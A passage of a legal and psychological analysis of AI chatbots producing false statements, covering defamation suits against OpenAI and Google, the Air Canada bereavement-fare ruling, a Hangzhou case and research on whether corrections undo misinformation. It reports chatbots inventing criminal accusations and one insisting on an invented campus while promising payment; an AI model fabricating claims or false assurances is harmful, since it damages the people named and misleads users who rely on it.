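Injury complicates this because Delaware recognises defamation *per se*, under which a claimant in certain categories of case needn't prove financial loss. Accusations of crime and of professional misconduct are traditional examples, and the Mill Street sentence makes both. The law presumes harm in these cases because reputational damage is hard to trace. For example, a customer who goes elsewhere doesn't usually tell the pharmacist why.

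Other jurisdictions require more than publication. Tennessee courts don't presume damage, though they accept humiliation or emotional distress as injury. In England and Wales, according to the media-law blog Inforrm, a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which would be difficult if the only reader disbelieved the statement. "The wrong is complete at publication" is therefore accurate where courts presume damage, but elsewhere publication is necessary and may not be sufficient.

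American claimants also have to prove fault. A private person such as the pharmacist generally has to show negligence, meaning the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning the publisher, with or without ill will, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### Repeating, reprinting and retracting

Someone who repeats a libel publishes it again and can be liable in their own right. If the newcomer posts the story in a local group, she becomes a defendant alongside whoever is responsible for the assistant. Quinn Emanuel notes that fault may be easier to prove against her than in older cases, because there will be a record of what she asked, what she received and what she did next. That record may show she had reason to doubt the story.

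Courts once treated each sale of a libel as a new publication with its own time limit for suing. In 1849 an English court ruled for the Duke of Brunswick, whose servant had bought a seventeen-year-old back issue of a newspaper containing a libel on him. The Duke could sue over that sale even though the time limit on the original publication had long passed.

The *single publication rule* replaced the multiple publication rule in most American states, and England adopted a version in 2013. A whole edition of a newspaper or book counts as one publication, and the time limit for suing runs from its first release. Courts have extended the rule to web pages. People may still read a libel that has been in an archive for ten years, but each new reading doesn't give its subject a new claim.

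The rule fits generated text badly because a chatbot does not publish a fixed edition. It composes an answer for each user, often in new words, and may make, omit or embellish the accusation from one answer to the next. A court could reasonably treat each answer as a separate publication. That would give the pharmacist more claims, but the company would have no single text to take down. None of the AI cases below has settled the point.

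Many American states have retraction statutes, which deal with publishers who take a statement back and typically limit damages. In California, a person who is libelled by a newspaper and doesn't demand a correction can recover only provable financial losses. In Georgia, a plaintiff must request a correction or retraction to be eligible for punitive damages. In both states, a newspaper that retracts a libel is still treated as having published it.

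Legislators passed these statutes because they thought prompt corrections were worth encouraging, and probably because they believed corrections repair some of the damage. But they also wanted to protect newspapers from ruinous awards, so a cap on damages is weak evidence about what readers believe after a correction. Adams notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract as grounds for inferring actual malice.

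### A reader who didn't believe it

The first American ruling to apply these rules to a chatbot concerned output read by one person. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT made up an accusation, replying that Mark Walters, a radio host who also worked with the foundation, was accused of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in July 2023.

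Riehl was about as well protected from the error as a reader can be. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open his link and that the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training data. He knew from experience that it made things up, and he had a copy of the real complaint. Within about ninety minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Judge Tracie Cason at first refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. There were three independent grounds:

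- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the reply as stating "actual facts", and Riehl himself didn't believe it.
- Walters hadn't shown negligence, and as a public figure he would have needed to show actual malice.
- He had no recoverable damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

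MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* quotes OpenAI's earlier argument that there had been "no publication". Cason's ruling doesn't depend on that argument, so it doesn't support the idea that a private chat is exempt from defamation law. The ruling also doesn't fit neatly with a rule that harm occurs at reading. Riehl read and understood the words, but Walters still lost, partly because Riehl didn't believe them.

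The part of the ruling on fault matters more for someone like the pharmacist. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful the developer had been. Under that reasoning, the pharmacist could lose half her customers to a false sentence and recover nothing, because the company had met the ordinary standard of its industry. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that OpenAI more or less sets that standard itself.

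Goldman is otherwise critical of the lawsuit and draws only limited lessons from it, which seems right. Walters's lawyers had a good answer to the point about disclaimers, arguing that a gossip doesn't escape blame by opening with "Now this may not be true". The newcomer, unlike Riehl, has no court file to check the answer against. After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said they were considering their options, the ABA Journal reported. A year later, Inforrm still regarded the case as one of the most significant on generated text, but noted that its reasoning may weaken as people come to trust AI more.

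### Customers who allegedly did

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. The summary allegedly stated that the state's Attorney General was suing the company for deceptive practices, but there was no such lawsuit. The summary listed sources that, according to the complaint, didn't support the statement, though listing them would have made it look as though someone had checked it.

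The alleged damage in this case goes beyond people reading the text and includes lost business. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the company is claiming between $110 million and $210 million. These cancellations are less than one per cent of the claim. The rest must come from losses that are harder to count, such as business from customers who never called.

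No court has tested these claims. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, where it was still in the pre-trial phase in late February. If the company can prove its account, its case will match the Mill Street example much more closely than Walters's did, because its customers had an ordinary reason to look it up and no special knowledge of how such summaries go wrong.

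Robby Starbuck's case is slightly further along. Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and claims that he had a criminal record. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who tried to help wrote to him that she had failed and had resigned. Google's legal department then received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, the second two days before the first statement in the lawsuit.

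On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. The rules at that stage required Adams to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true, and in Delaware a claim needs only a possibility of success to proceed. Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone. For the purposes of the motion, Google had accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Much of the argument was about who had read the statements. Starbuck pointed to his children and colleagues, and to two unnamed people who had approached him. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He also relied on a figure that the AI had allegedly generated, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't claim that the tool routinely produced falsehoods and then rely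 on its statistics. The objection is strong outside a courtroom, but Adams held only that the figure might be accurate, and warned that proving who received the statements could be difficult later.

The ruling separates Starbuck's case from Walters's on two relevant points. Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. Cason had evidence of exactly which warnings Riehl saw, but Adams had none about Google's disclaimers and declined to guess. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) was still discussing the case in September, calling its theory of actual malice "sensational" because Starbuck also relies on the AI's alleged admission that Google had engineered it to be biased against him.

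His notices may help him more than the admission. Quinn Emanuel explains that courts traditionally measure fault at the time of publication, so a complaint that reaches a newspaper after it has printed a story does not show what the editor knew when the story was published. A chatbot's next answer is a new communication, made after the company has received the complaint. If courts accept this argument, the lack of a fixed edition would make fault easier to prove, although it also makes generated text hard to withdraw.

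### 128 days in Munich

A German case provides the clearest record of how long a remedy can take. Two publishing companies in the same Munich media group found that Google's AI Overviews linked them to subscription scams in searches that combined each company's name with *Betrugsmasche*, the German for a fraud scheme. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* and other reports give the main dates, all in 2026.

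| Date | Event | Days since first record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The publishers document a false Overview | 0 |
| 26 January | A second search produces a similar answer | 6 |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer sends Google formal notice | 13 |
| 10 February | A third search still produces a similar answer | 21 |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information | 35 |
| 23 April | The court holds a hearing | 93 |
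| 28 May | The court grants an injunction | 128 |

Some of the delay was clerical. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers complained by letter and email, Google replied that it couldn't process the email, and they had to resubmit the complaint through an online form.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that searches with the word "scam" later produced other summaries, which the publishers did not challenge, so the false text cannot be assumed to have stayed up for 128 days. Some of these later summaries warned readers not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious business. Similar accusations were still appearing 21 days after the first record and eight days after formal notice. The better summaries appeared before the legal remedy, but neither would have helped anyone who searched in late January unless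 they searched again.

The court held Google directly liable. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court reasoned that the Overview had combined material from several pages, arranged it under headings that no source contained, and presented the result as an independent answer. The editorial headnotes published with LG München I therefore describe Overviews as Google's own content, so Google can't use the legal protections for companies that merely host or index other people's words. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* reports that the court also found it insufficient to display a notice advising users to check the answer.

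The preliminary injunction bars Google from making or spreading the claims about the publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google has announced an appeal. German courts are still working out the principle. A Frankfurt court dismissed a complaint by plastic surgeons in September 2025 because it found that the Overview was not false when read as a whole. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the Munich judgment and a Berlin ruling from days later as part of an emerging debate.

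Keene's case suggests that the wait can be much longer. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, is suing Google in Illinois over Overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his latest complaint, filed on 14 October 2026. He says he first complained in May 2025 and Google apologised privately. Yet he alleges that an Overview still said he was serving a life sentence in June 2026, and that another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" that September. A judge had let part of the case proceed earlier the same month. The allegations have not been proved.

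If Keene is right, an apology did not stop the same system from producing more accusations, some of them new. A newspaper that withdraws an article doesn't face this risk, because the article's text is fixed.

### Who publishes an answer that someone asked for?

A newspaper decides what to print, whereas an AI assistant writes about someone only in response to a user's question. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a guide from the law firm Benesch, leaves open whether the publisher of the assistant's answer is the platform, the user or no one.

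The argument for blaming the user has some merit, but the Munich publishers' case shows its weakness. Without Riehl's question there would have been no accusation against Walters, and OpenAI argued that Riehl had misused the tool on purpose. In the Munich case, someone had to add the word "scam" to the search, but Google's autocomplete suggested it, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). A user who accepts the suggestion contributes one word, which Google chose, to a text that Google's system then writes.

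A better test is where the damaging content came from. The newcomer asked which pharmacy to use. She supplied no accusation, so it would be strange to treat her as its publisher when it appeared on her screen. It would be different if she had asked for a convincing rumour about forged prescriptions and then posted it. American courts use a similar distinction when they apply Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what others post. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) describes the courts as separating companies that host content from those that materially contribute to it. How the statute applies to generated text remains unsettled.

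The idea that no one publishes a generated answer is the legal version of the view that a machine's sentence has no speaker. The Munich court avoided this problem by attributing the text to the company without deciding whether the software asserts anything. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory's main advantage for the publishers is practical, because it identifies a defendant who can change the output.

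There is no defamation when the only reader is the person described, because the statement hasn't been published to anyone else. If the pharmacist asks the assistant about her own shop and reads that she lost her licence for forgery, she may be horrified, but she hasn't been defamed. This is why Adams had to consider whether Starbuck might have been the only recipient of the 22 statements. The judge inferred that he wasn't, because inferences had to favour Starbuck at that stage.

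Proving publication will often be difficult because people often discover such errors by looking themselves up. A screenshot of one's own search proves that the system can produce the sentence, but not that it has shown the sentence to anyone else, especially when answers vary between users. The screenshot is more useful to a safety designer than in court, because it may reveal the error before anyone else reads it.

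The rule also shows that defamation law covers only harm to reputation. If the pharmacist is the only person who reads the sentence, her distress is real and may last, but her reputation is intact. A safety framework that copied the legal boundary would exclude her distress and any other harm that a text does to its own reader.

### A completed wrong and an irreparable harm

The point at which a wrong is complete does not determine how long its damage lasts. Trespass, for example, is complete when someone steps onto a lawn without permission, but the grass usually recovers. So even if defamation is complete once a single person has read the words, that alone does not show that an AI system should treat a defamatory reply as irreversible from that moment.

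American courts already treat whether a wrong is complete and whether its harm is irreparable as separate issues. A claimant who wants a preliminary injunction generally has to show both a good chance of winning and a likelihood of irreparable harm. The second requirement would be pointless if every completed wrong were irreparable.

Damages are the main remedy, and they work well for some of the losses in these cases. If Wolf River lost a contract worth $20,000 in profit, a payment of $20,000 comes close to making up for it, so the loss is compensable in the terms used for agents' actions. But the assistant can't make the payment, and the company will probably make it only after a long dispute. Walters lost his claim 22 months after filing it. A small pharmacy could close in that time, and damages would then replace its income but might not restore the business.

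Compensation also depends on fault, which is unrelated to whether the loss can be repaired. If two pharmacists suffered identical losses from identical sentences, but only one case involved a careless company, only the pharmacist in that case would recover damages. The absence of an award is therefore not evidence that the harm is permanent, and neither is the fact that the wrong is complete at publication. Courts withhold damages for many reasons, including to avoid making careful publishers pay for every error.

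Corrections come closer to undoing the statement itself. A newspaper doesn't know who read a given article, but if a chatbot company keeps logs of prompts and answers and can identify the users in them, it could in principle find the newcomer and tell her that the pharmacist's licence is valid. This would be more precise than a newspaper's correction, though it wouldn't reach the neighbour she told.

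An injunction mostly protects people who haven't read the statement yet. The Munich order can prevent new accusations, but it doesn't change the mind of someone who read the old one in January and cancelled a subscription. American judges are wary of such orders because the rule against prior restraint limits courts' power to forbid speech in advance.

The presumption of damage is the part of defamation law that best supports a stricter view. Judges presume damage partly because nobody can trace how a false accusation spreads. If the pharmacist can't find out which customers heard the story, she can't correct it with each of them, and a court can't calculate exactly what she lost. This is a reason to doubt that a remedy will reach everyone, but it doesn't show that the remedy fails with the people it does reach.

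Defamation law supports a fairly narrow precaution. Before delivery, a system can discard a factual accusation against an identifiable person and nobody has a claim. Afterwards, the company depends on remedies that are slow, uncertain and partly controlled by other people. That is a good reason to check such accusations before sending them, even if most of the resulting harm turns out to be repairable. It is not a reason to check text that accuses nobody, such as a recipe. Defamation law also does nothing for the newcomer, who may have moved her prescriptions to a worse and more expensive shop. Her reputation is unharmed, so any claim she made would have to rest on her reliance on the sentence.

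## Court rulings on misrepresentation: harm at reliance

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to act, usually by entering a contract. Defamation can be complete once a third party has read the words, but a misrepresentation gives nobody a claim until a reader relies on it. If the newcomer reads that the Mill Street pharmacist forged prescriptions but ignores this and goes there anyway, she has no claim for misrepresentation. The pharmacist has none either, however many customers she loses, because she never relied on the statement.

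### What a claimant has to prove

English law sorts misrepresentations by the speaker's state of mind. A misrepresentation is *fraudulent* if the speaker knows the statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true, *negligent* if the speaker believes it but hasn't taken reasonable care to check it, and *innocent* if the speaker believes it on reasonable grounds.

Before the 1960s, courts in England and Scotland generally awarded damages for misrepresentation only if it was fraudulent. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, the bank gave a favourable reference, and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The Lords held that a careless speaker can owe damages even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

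A claim for negligent misrepresentation now has five elements:

- the speaker owed the claimant a duty of care
- the statement was untrue or misleading
- the speaker was careless in making it
- the claimant reasonably relied on it
- the reliance caused a loss

The newcomer's main difficulty would be establishing a duty of care. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cramaso LLP v Ogilvie-Grant, Earl of Seafield and Others* (2014), Lord Reed quotes an earlier judge's description of the typical case, in which the speaker knows what transaction the listener has in mind and that the listener will very likely rely on the answer. A newcomer who asks an assistant which pharmacy to use has revealed the transaction, but perhaps only to a machine. She also wants to deal with a pharmacy, not the assistant's developer, and Lord Toulson adds that a claimant needs cogent grounds for a duty when the resulting deal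 is with a third party. Jasper Wong argues in *Counsel* magazine that a business that markets a chatbot as an intelligent assistant probably does owe its customers this duty, though no British court has settled the point.

A chatbot's mistake will seldom count as fraud. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published in July 2026. The taskforce thinks a developer or user could commit deceit through a chatbot only if they intended the false output or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Most disputes will therefore be about whether the company was careless.

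### A bereavement fare from Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply also linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel.

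Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day for $794.98, and on 16 November booked a flight home for $845.38. They applied for the discount on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot's reply, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Like the Munich court, he therefore didn't need to decide whether a machine can assert anything.

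The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check the first against the second. Sources placed beside a system's answers can likewise fail to correct a wrong answer, because a reader who has no reason to doubt the answer has no reason to open the link.

Rivers calculated that two bereavement fares with taxes would have cost $979.48. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that he understood Moffatt to have paid, and awarded the difference of $650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

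The award gave Moffatt roughly what they would have had if the chatbot's answer had been true. Air Canada could have done the same by paying the refund in November 2022 instead of offering a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept. A company can sometimes repair a false statement about its own policy by honouring it, but no one can repair the sentence about the pharmacist that way.

The decision is a weak precedent. McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Even so, Wong could find no other authority that directly addressed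 the issue.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

A promise such as "I will pay you" isn't a statement of existing fact, so the person who receives it has to show that it binds the company.

A Chinese court decided such a case in January 2026. In June 2025, a user had asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When the user objected, it insisted that the campus existed. According to City News Service, it also offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

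The court dismissed the claim. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the judges didn't regard the chatbot's offer as a declaration of the developer's intent, since an AI system is not a legal subject and can't act as anyone's agent. They also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove the developer was at fault. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the user had shown no concrete harm. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

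Both Rivers and the Hangzhou judges denied that a chatbot is a legal person, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions from this. Rivers held the company responsible for the chatbot's words, while the Hangzhou judges decided that the chatbot's promise bound no one. The facts of the cases explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own rules to Moffatt, who was about to buy a ticket and then spent money. The Hangzhou user asked a general-purpose system about somebody else's campus and found the error himself. The newcomer used the same kind of system as the Hangzhou user, but what she did next was closer to what Moffatt did.

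No general rule about chatbots' assurances has emerged elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reports a California ruling against a man who relied on assurances from the support chatbot of the publishing platform Substack, and answers the question in its title with "Maybe". According to Enyo Law's summary, the UK taskforce thinks a company may be liable if it holds a chatbot out as communicating on its behalf or represents that the chatbot's statements are correct. The taskforce found no English decision on whether an AI can make a statement for a company.

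Some laws allow a court to intervene before anyone relies on a text. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ordered a cosmetic clinic to stop its chatbot's false claims. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association brought the case, not a misled patient. The court applied competition law and treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting. The clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and as of June 2026 the judgment wasn't final.

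### The time before anyone acts

If the wrong depends on reliance, the speaker has some time to prevent it. The classic English case is *With v O'Flanagan* (1936). A doctor who was selling his practice gave its income accurately in January 1934. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyers signed the contract in May, most of the patients had left. Because he had not told the buyers, the Court of Appeal let them rescind the contract. Lord Wright reasoned that a statement meant to bring about a contract is "a continuing representation", which remains in effect until the other party acts on it.

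*Cramaso* applies the same idea to an email. The owners of a Scottish grouse moor wanted a tenant who would invest in it. In August 2006 their chief executive wrote an email for a prospective tenant, who later withdrew, estimating the number of grouse. The estimate was far too high because it came from counts in the parts of the moor with the most grouse. In September he copied the information into a new email, which reached a second candidate, Alistair Erskine, on 2 October. Erskine formed a partnership to take the lease, which the parties began signing on 8 December.

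The owners therefore had 67 days to correct the email. Lower courts had rejected the partnership's claim because the partnership didn't exist when Erskine received the email. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because the owners had implicitly repeated the estimate to the partnership by continuing to negotiate without withdrawing it. If they had withdrawn it in time, or if Erskine had discovered the truth before signing, the error could not have led to the lease and there would have been no claim. Lord Reed quotes a judge who wrote in 1850 that in such a case the misrepresentation counts for "just absolutely nothing".

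A correction before reliance can thus prevent the wrong, and sometimes the speaker has a duty to send one. Lord Reed notes that someone who makes a false statement innocently and later discovers the error may owe damages for keeping quiet. The duty also covers statements that were true at first, like the doctor's.

An AI company would often not notice that it had anything to correct. The doctor knew that his patients had left, but if an assistant correctly writes on Monday that a pharmacy is open until eight, and the pharmacy changes its hours on Wednesday, probably nobody at the company will realize that the answer is now wrong. These cases also involved people negotiating a contract with each other, and it is much less clear that a developer has to keep checking an answer about somebody else's shop.

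How long a false statement can be corrected before it causes harm depends on when the reader acts on it. Moffatt relied on the chatbot twice, five days apart. A correction on 13 November would have come after they had paid for the flight to Toronto but before they had paid for the flight home, although they would still have needed a way back.

### Rescission and what prevents it

If a misrepresentation leads a reader to sign a contract, the main way to undo the contract is *rescission*. A court, or sometimes the misled party, sets the contract aside as though it had never existed, and each side returns what it received. Rescission therefore goes further than a retraction in Caponetto's sense, which ends a commitment only from the time of the retraction.

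English law allows rescission, which restores the parties to their earlier position, even for an innocent misrepresentation, but damages generally require fraud or carelessness. In some non-fraudulent cases, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 lets judges keep the contract in force and award damages instead.

Four things can bar rescission:

- **Affirmation.** The misled party learns the truth and chooses to continue with the contract.
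- **Delay.** In *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), the Court of Appeal refused to let a buyer return a painting, wrongly sold as a Constable, after five years.
- **Third-party rights.** Someone else has paid for the property in good faith, without knowing of the misrepresentation.
- **Impossibility of restoration.** One side has consumed what it received or changed it too much to give it back.

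Judges accept approximate restoration. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878), a company had bought an island phosphate mine from promoters who hid their own interest in the sale. The House of Lords let the company return the mine even though it had extracted some of the phosphate, as long as it accounted for the profits. By the standards used for agents' actions, the sale was partly reversible and partly compensable, because the company could return the mine and make up the difference with money.

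The bar on third-party rights is also narrower than the corresponding rule for agents. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a change stops being exactly restorable once an outsider has seen it. A court asks whether the outsider has acquired a right that rescission would take away. Ten people can read a misleading sales brochure without affecting the buyer's right to return the goods, but she can lose that right by reselling them to one innocent person. Courts can be this permissive because they restore property and obligations and disregard what anyone remembers.

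A purchase can quickly become impossible to undo, as Moffatt's did. Air Canada could have cancelled the ticket and returned the money until take-off on 12 November. Once Moffatt had flown, damages were the only remedy left. If Air Canada had taken reasonable care, the misrepresentation would have been innocent, and Moffatt would probably have had no remedy by then.

Rescission would not help the newcomer, because the pharmacy she moved to misled nobody and can keep what she paid it. But she can undo most of the change herself by moving her prescriptions back. A safety framework has more reason to care whether the people involved can reverse a transaction than whether a court will.

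### Noon and one o'clock

With a small change to the example, both kinds of claim can arise from the same facts. Suppose a rival pharmacy runs the assistant and sells a delivery plan for £60 a year. At noon, the assistant sends the newcomer the false sentence about the Mill Street pharmacist. At one o'clock, it sends a correction stating that her licence is valid. Assume the rival was careless and the court presumes damage from such an accusation.

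| What the newcomer does | Defamation of the pharmacist | Misrepresentation to the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sentence at 12.05, reads the correction at one and buys nothing | Complete at 12.05 | None |
| Reads the sentence at 12.05 and buys the plan at 12.30 | Complete at 12.05 | Complete at 12.30 |
| Reads the sentence at 12.05, misses the correction and buys the plan at two | Complete at 12.05 | Probably complete at two |
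| Reads both messages together at 1.30 and buys nothing | Doubtful, since the accusation arrives with its correction | None |

If she hasn't bought anything by one o'clock, the correction prevents the wrong to her, while the pharmacist can at most expect it to limit the damage. If she bought the plan at 12.30, it is too late to prevent the wrong, but she learns from the correction that she has grounds to cancel. She could then return the plan for her £60, perhaps less the value of any deliveries. She would have to decide fairly soon, because she may lose the right to rescind if she keeps using the plan after learning the truth.

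The outcome is less certain if she misses the correction. Lord Wright explained that a representation keeps its effect while it remains operative in the mind of the person who received it, and an unopened message doesn't change what that person believes. The rival could argue that it took reasonable care by writing within the hour. But the correction protects the newcomer only if she reads it, so a company that records only when it sent a correction doesn't know whether the recipient read it in time.

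She might also read the correction at one, accept it, and still buy the plan at two because Mill Street now makes her uneasy. She would almost certainly have no claim, since she knew the truth when she paid. Judges treat a falsehood as having no further effect once the reader discovers the truth, but here the noon message still caused the sale.

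## Experiments on whether a correction undoes a text

The newcomer may still feel uneasy about Mill Street after she reads and accepts a correction, and take her prescriptions elsewhere. Psychologists use the term *continued influence effect* for people's tendency to keep using a claim in their reasoning after they learn that it is false. They have measured it for more than thirty years, mostly with invented stories. More recently, other researchers have measured how much AI-written text changes people's minds. Very few experiments combine the two by having an AI make a mistake and then correcting it.

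### A fire in an empty closet

The term "continued influence effect" comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). American psychology students read a booklet of messages about a warehouse fire at their own pace. The fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in that closet, and later read that the closet had been empty. The control group learned straight away that it was empty.

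Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group mentioned the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, cite an effect size of d = 1.521. This statistic gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

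The control group makes it possible to test whether a correction undoes a text. Both groups finish with the same facts about the closet, so if the correction fully worked, they would explain the fire in the same way.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with a small sample of 44 French speakers. The false claim came in the sixth of fifteen messages and the correction in the thirteenth. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each question. As in the original experiment, those who had read the false claim gave it more weight.

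An earlier experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers had a different result. Their control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. These readers mentioned paint and gas as often as the people who had first read the false claim. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may have worked. Connor Desai and Reimers thought instead that the mention of paint and gas had influenced both groups. If they are right, a company that told all its users that the Mill Street pharmacist did *not* forge prescriptions would introduce the accusation to people who had never seen it.

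### How much remains on average

Most studies find a much smaller effect than the original warehouse study did. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of the false claim, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only –0.05 (roughly d = 0.1). This is about a fifteenth of the effect in the warehouse study, and it only just passed the usual test for statistical significance.

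For false claims about science, Chan and Albarracín reported in 2023 that attempts to debunk them were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from averaging two different comparisons:

- The *correction effect* compares people who read a false claim and a correction with people who read only the false claim. It measures whether the correction did anything.
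- The *misinformation persistence effect* compares people who read both with people who read neither. It measures whether anything is left.

Chan and Albarracín pooled two figures with opposite signs, one for how much of a text's effect corrections removed and one for how much they left behind. The pooled figure was d = 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A result near zero means that corrections removed about as much as they left behind, not that they had no effect.

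Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, partly because only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects. But they agree that corrections help, and report the correction effect alone as d = 0.39.

A false sentence would be irreversible once somebody had read it if the correction effect were zero, and reversible, at least in the reader's mind, if the persistence effect were zero. On average, neither effect is zero, but both averages may be too high. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failures, and that those who study persistence tend not to publish cases in which little persisted.

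### What makes a correction work better

Across the studies they pooled, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world and came from the source of the original error. Corrections worked less well if that source had seemed credible, if people had encountered the claim several times, or if time had passed before the correction.

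A quick correction isn't enough by itself to undo a false claim. Johnson and Seifert found that people who read the correction immediately drew as many conclusions from the false claim as people who read it later. This counts against the theory that readers draw conclusions early and then fail to revise them. Laurent and colleagues describe another account, in which the false claim stays in memory and comes to mind automatically, so the reader has to recall the correction each time to counteract it.

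A correction also tends to work better if it supplies an alternative explanation. "The closet was empty" removes the cause of the fire without replacing it, whereas evidence of arson would provide another cause. Chan and Albarracin quote a 2023 review by Bode and colleagues that recommends alternative explanations and detailed arguments over simple denials. For the newcomer, such an explanation might be "I confused her with a pharmacist in another county who has the same surname." An assistant can offer this only if it is true, and often nobody knows why a model produced a false sentence.

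An assistant that notices its mistake within the same conversation has some advantages in correcting it, because it is the original source and can write to the same reader within minutes. Its main disadvantage is that the reader probably found the assistant credible, since they chose to ask it.

### Belief echoes

A reader can completely stop believing a false claim about someone and still like that person less. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) ran three experiments with negative political information and found that attitudes stayed less favorable after participants learned the information was false, even when the correction came immediately.

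Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this happens. An *affective* echo is largely unconscious and arises because the accusation affects the reader's feelings more than the correction does. In a *cognitive* echo, the reader accepts that the claim was false but reasons that someone who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. Affective echoes appeared among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the accusation suited the reader's existing views.

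The second kind makes more sense for a politician with enemies than for a pharmacist a model picked by accident. A false accusation from a rival might be weak evidence of a real dispute, but a model's error needn't be evidence of anything about the pharmacist. An assistant could explain this in its correction, although that would do less to counter an unconscious reaction.

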